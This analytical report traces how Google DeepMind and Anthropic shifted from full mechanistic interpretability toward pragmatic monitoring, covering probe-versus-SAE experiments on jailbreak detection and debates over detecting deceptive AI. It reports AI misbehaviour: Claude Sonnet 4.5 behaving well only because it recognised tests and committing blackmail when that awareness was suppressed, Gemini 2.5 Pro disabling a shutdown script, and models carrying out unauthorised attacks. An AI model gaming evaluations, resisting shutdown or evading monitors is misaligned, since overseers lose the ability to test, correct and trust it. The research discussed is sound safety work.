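Critics said from the start that it would be hard to hold Anthropic to the roadmap. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked firmer promises, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals. They still came to see the roadmap as valuable, because it shows outsiders what Anthropic is trying to do and makes its progress easier to assess.

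Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, calling the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He argues that everyone else has to rely on trust because Anthropic can change the policy's contents whenever it likes.

Holden Karnofsky argues for revisable goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He led the work on the new policy at Anthropic but writes that the views are his own. He argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the company making it has predicted the future well, and that otherwise it ties the company to work that may no longer be worth doing. He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessments by putting enormous pressure on staff to conclude that a model hadn't crossed certain thresholds, since admitting that it had could have forced the company to stop development.

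In Karnofsky's experience, goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where trying for a personal record produces a better time than trying for a world record. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak in certain dangerous areas, because that goal was within reach and required many departments to cooperate. Its more distant security goals were so daunting that they gave people little idea of what to do next. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to give staff a strong incentive to meet the roadmap's goals, even without the threat of a pause.

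The training-data part of the retired goal supports Karnofsky's view. Anthropic tried the new check, found that it caught nothing its other reviews had missed, and stopped spending time on it. A binding commitment would have kept people doing work of little value. The company also admitted that it had done less red-teaming than it intended, though it could have left this out.

The interpretability part fits his argument less well. Embarrassment motivates a company only if people can tell that it missed its goal, and nobody can tell that from an update that leaves out whether it did. Anthropic also did not say that extra signal from interpretability had turned out to be the wrong goal. On the same day, it replaced its completed policy goal with two new ones, due on December 15, 2026 and January 15, 2027. For alignment, it kept only the promise to update the public constitution within 90 days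 of deploying a model trained on a new version.

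## How Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their interpretability aims

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and then tested whether they were useful. The team reasoned that a method that could one day reveal deception should already make some useful task easier. It chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, because the results could be measured and people outside interpretability cared about the problem.

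### A contest between probes and sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2025, had predicted that a probe limited to a few sparse-autoencoder features would do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests, even if it did worse on familiar ones. An ordinary probe can use any direction in a model's activity, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe limited to a few features should have less room for such mistakes.

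They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, by reading its activity at layer 20. The unfamiliar requests came from different collections and used different disguises.

| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Four, mostly role-playing prompts | Two others |
| Harmless tasks applied to a request | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
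| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The harmless tasks keep alarming words but change what the user is asking for. For example, a user might ask how many words a bomb recipe contains. A detector that reacts only to vocabulary will mistake this for a request for help with a bomb.

The score was the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary probes scored 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score on unfamiliar requests is impressive. The training score means little, because a probe on this model could almost certainly have fitted random labels on the same number of examples.

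Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe with about 20 features worked on new requests of the same kind as the training data but was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The problem arose partly because the autoencoder had lost relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, the score fell by less than 0.001 on the training examples but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. With the larger drop, the probe would rank a harmless request above a harmful one about one time in 20, instead of one in 1,000.

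Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why their prediction failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have had equally good features for the accidental differences, in which case a probe would be no more likely to use the features for the real differences.

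The autoencoder did help the team find a fault in its data. In an early version, only the harmless requests included questions, and the team noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two groups very well. They corrected this before the contest, which also helped the ordinary probe. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for faults in datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. Nanda and another member of the DeepMind team took part in both projects, so the findings are not fully independent.

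Google DeepMind then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but continued to work on interpretability. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results would not have justified this change without other groups' disappointing results on detecting concepts, steering models and making them forget things. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

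The contest suited probes because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples. An auditor searching for a flaw that nobody has thought of has no such examples. Nanda (2025) made a similar distinction in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but perform worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

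### Nanda's forecast of unreliable safeguards

In May 2025, shortly after Amodei had called for a race to understand AI, Nanda argued in a personal capacity that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He had once believed that it could. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can behave just as an aligned one would, so behavioural tests can't rule deception out.
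2. Many people conclude that safety has to depend on interpretability, since a model should find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers.
3. This conclusion applies a strict standard to behavioural tests and a lenient one to interpretability, which has equally deep problems.
4. Neither approach will therefore make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable, unless research methods change fundamentally.

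Most of the argument rests on the third step. Nanda points out that current tools miss some features and that researchers have no known right answer to check their explanations against. Models seem to combine some tidy, readable structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part but can't be sure. Studying the largest models will probably require a lot of AI labour, which adds errors, and a clever model might learn to make its computations unreadable to the tools. Finding no signs of deception would also be weak evidence that there is none, because nobody knows how much of a model researchers have to understand before they can rely on such a result.

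Nanda still wanted companies to invest in interpretability as one layer of protection among several. Probes take so little compute that they can monitor everything a model does and trigger slower, more accurate checks when something looks wrong. Steering can make a test more informative by stopping a model from recognising that it is being tested. Interpretability tools can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers can then test in other ways.

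A weak method can add a lot if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a monitor reading a model's written reasoning misses 20 percent of harmful actions, and a probe misses half. If their failures are unrelated, only 10 percent get past both. But if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, it adds nothing. Shared failures also limit how much more checks can help. Ten checks with unrelated failures that each miss half of all harmful actions would together miss about one in 1,000. But if one harmful action in 100 is of a kind that no check can detect, the combined miss rate can't fall below 1 percent.

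The five questions from the start of this report give mixed results for Nanda's forecast.

- *What does it predict?* It is reasonably clear that he means evaluating and monitoring superintelligent systems, by any method that continues current research.
- *By what date?* He gives none.
- *What would count?* He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Even if superintelligent test subjects existed, showing this with the confidence intervals used earlier would take about 3,700 trials without a single failure.
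- *Who decides?* He doesn't name anyone.
- *How confident was he?* Not very, by his own account, and he gives no number.

The forecast therefore can't be scored yet. A method that clearly worked could refute it, but repeated failures would never fully confirm it, because a later method might still succeed. Nanda also made an exception for research by large numbers of very capable AI systems, because he did not feel able to predict its results. The exception was sensible, but AI agents now do a growing share of research, so it may eventually cover most of the important work.

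Nanda's forecast is also compatible with Anthropic's aim for 2027. A tool that caught three-quarters of the serious flaws in 2027's models would detect most problems but fall far short of 99.9 percent against something much smarter than people. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead", but that judgment is about understanding models rather than detecting problems in them.

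### What Google DeepMind gave up

On December 1, 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They answered the question of whether this meant giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes", but added that they felt great about their actual goal of making very capable AI turn out well.

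They gave two reasons. First, progress towards full understanding had disappointed them, both in their own work and in other people's. For example, sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and models often compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, which makes it hard to tell what the part was doing. Second, models had become much more interesting to study because they now showed behaviour that earlier models hardly displayed, such as evaluation awareness. Researchers could therefore work on some safety problems directly instead of preparing for them in theory.

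Google DeepMind's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 percent, but largely because it recognised the tests. When Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted a direction that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The group had derived the direction from just one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind thought the steering itself was unlikely to have caused the misbehaviour, but recommended checking.

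The team proposed that each project aim for a "North Star", a stepping stone towards safe AI, instead of full understanding. Researchers can't yet test a North Star directly, so each project would also have a "proxy task" that they can test now.

| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model organism a hidden goal and have people who don't know it try to find it |
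| Detect deception in future systems | Detect current models lying in natural situations, such as when asked whether they faked a test |
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress evaluation awareness in a current model and see how its behaviour changes |

A proxy task is meant to show researchers early on when they are wrong. The team wanted this because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. For months they had measured how accurately an autoencoder with a given number of active features rebuilt a model's activity. The scores improved, and a perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but the team could not say what a somewhat smaller error would let them do. When they switched to detecting harmful requests, they had a definite prediction and soon learned that it was false.

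Testing a prediction can serve as a proxy task in place of a benchmark. For example, a researcher who thinks a model misbehaves for a particular reason can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then try the change. Researchers may also start a project from curiosity, without a task, but the team advises them to set a time limit in advance, ideally two weeks. It then advises looking for a practical test of what they think they have found, and usually moving on if they can't find one.

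The team also recommended trying the simplest method first, even if it involves no interpretability. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it had been told to finish a set of maths problems and also to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. Once the team made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Some other companies' models occasionally still resisted after the same clarification, so confusion doesn't explain every case.

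Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" might score very well and still be useless against a model that lies more carefully. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal behind it. That is much easier for known forms of deception than for unknown ones, so proxy tasks don't solve the problem with judging a detector by planted flaws.

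In a companion post, Google DeepMind said it no longer hopes to prove that a model is aligned. It now concentrates on explaining problems that a model's behaviour has already revealed and on building monitors to catch others. If a model does something alarming, such as adding a security hole to important monitoring code, researchers would gather evidence on whether it was scheming or confused. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

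### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, defended the older goal four days later. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons for wanting to understand networks fully.

One argument for seeking full understanding of a model is that it could settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the model is scheming. Gao compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess at the cause of a fault. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state as it runs, often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong at once.

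The other reason is that future AI may differ greatly from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know when it will stop working. A method they use only because it seems to work may fail without warning, and Gao thinks many pragmatic methods certainly will fail at some point.

Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activity with what their explanations predict and see how much worse the network performs, as OpenAI did on a small scale in its 2023 study of neurons. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. In December 2025 every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers had to use weaker ones, but Gao saw this as room for improvement.

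A test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better, though, so the useful feedback comes from the weaker tests. Gao could point to progress on those. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model works out which of two people a sentence should name next. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out much of the network. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these circuits are in models that OpenAI trained from scratch to have few connections, while the 2022 circuit was in an ordinary model. Gao thinks researchers could extend the approach to existing models.

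Gao hopes to reach an "interpretable GPT-1", a fully understood equivalent of OpenAI's first GPT model, and to use it to learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. This milestone is nearer than understanding a current model, but it has no date. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but argues that the payoff is large enough to justify the attempt. Gao presents the goal as a hope, which is also how this report classifies it.

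Nanda and Lindsey both commented on drafts of the essay, and the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind wrote that it couldn't rule out ambitious research eventually succeeding, and it did not want that research to stop. It mainly wanted the next researcher entering the field to choose something more practical. The two sides still disagree about what should count as progress. Google DeepMind would judge ambitious research by what it helps people do, while Gao would accept better scores on measures of understanding, even if nobody could use the result yet.

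A reader of Gao's essay raised a harder problem for the ambitious side. Full understanding seems unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because the model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Letting the person look things up doesn't solve this, since something elsewhere in the model could invalidate the answer they find. If the goal is only to give better-supported answers than other methods do, it is unclear how it differs from the pragmatic goal. Another reader replied that a deeper understanding might be harder for a model to evade than a simple warning signal, and that someone who understands a fault could correct its cause. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for a large model.

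Critics of the pragmatic approach worried that it would discourage research aimed at understanding. One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked whether Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone promised results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has high overheads but has to compete with methods that don't, so research survives by winning that comparison rather than by producing understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail both as practical tools and as a way to understand models, partly because they can describe thoughts the model never had. That is a fair complaint about their reliability, but the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests they don't fail as practical tools.

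The neuron findings of 2026 later gave the ambitious side some encouragement, though they came too late to affect this exchange.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey's group had already taken a practical approach in 2025, but with less emphasis on tasks. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not especially helpful along the way. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the group steered the model towards thinking it was in ordinary use, to see what would happen, and found that it committed blackmail more often. Setting out to increase blackmail would have been a mistake, because researchers could have chosen a steering direction that caused misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thought this freer style suited people with excellent judgment and early access to new models, but probably not most researchers.

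The group had five members at the time. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team had adopted something close to its approach as policy. In the December 3, 2026 update, Lindsey says the team's research now focuses mainly on present-day safety, including monitoring for misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and on how training on one thing changes their behaviour elsewhere. The work that Lindsey expects to affect safety within 6 to 18 months would do so between June 2027 and June 2028.

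Lindsey's main reason is that safety work now needs interpretability. Developers are losing some of their ability to catch problems by reading what models write. Besides the evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read internal activity could make up for some of this loss. The team also spends more time investigating real incidents. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Anthropic has to explain the causes to the public as well as to its own engineers. The team also wants to help predict, before a model misbehaves, how a given kind of training will affect its alignment.

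At the start of the update, Lindsey explains the change without mentioning the 2027 aim. The new priorities are still closer to that aim than the old agenda was, because a monitor that caught hidden bad intentions would count towards it. On the later reading of "by 2027", the first half of the 6-to-18-month period also falls before the deadline. But Lindsey gives no catch rate or other target for judging the new work, and Anthropic had retired its dated goal for interpretability in alignment assessments only six weeks earlier.

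### Whether the old aim failed or the need came early

Google DeepMind openly expressed disappointment with sparse autoencoders after working on them for about a year and finding that its prediction about their usefulness was false. It changed course well before AI agents attacked real systems in the summer of 2026. Failure therefore explains much of its change in aims, although it also had better problems to work on because models had become more capable.

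Lindsey puts more weight on urgency, and with reason, since Anthropic had to explain two sets of unauthorised attacks by its models within a few weeks. But Lindsey says the priorities shifted over the past year, so the change probably began months before those attacks, though they may have sped it up. Evaluation awareness is a more likely cause, since it had already undermined Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 by the time Google DeepMind wrote about the case in December 2025.

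Expecting powerful AI sooner can justify such a change even if researchers are as optimistic as ever about the old agenda. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project of fully understanding models has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each year. Its chance of succeeding before powerful AI arrives is about 40 percent if that is ten years away, but only about 10 percent if it is two years away. A team whose forecast has moved from ten years to two should probably switch to something that can help sooner.

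Anthropic's researchers turned to more limited tools both because they needed answers soon and because they were still far from fully understanding their models. If they had been close, the loss of readable reasoning and the need to investigate attacks would have been strong reasons to continue toward that goal.
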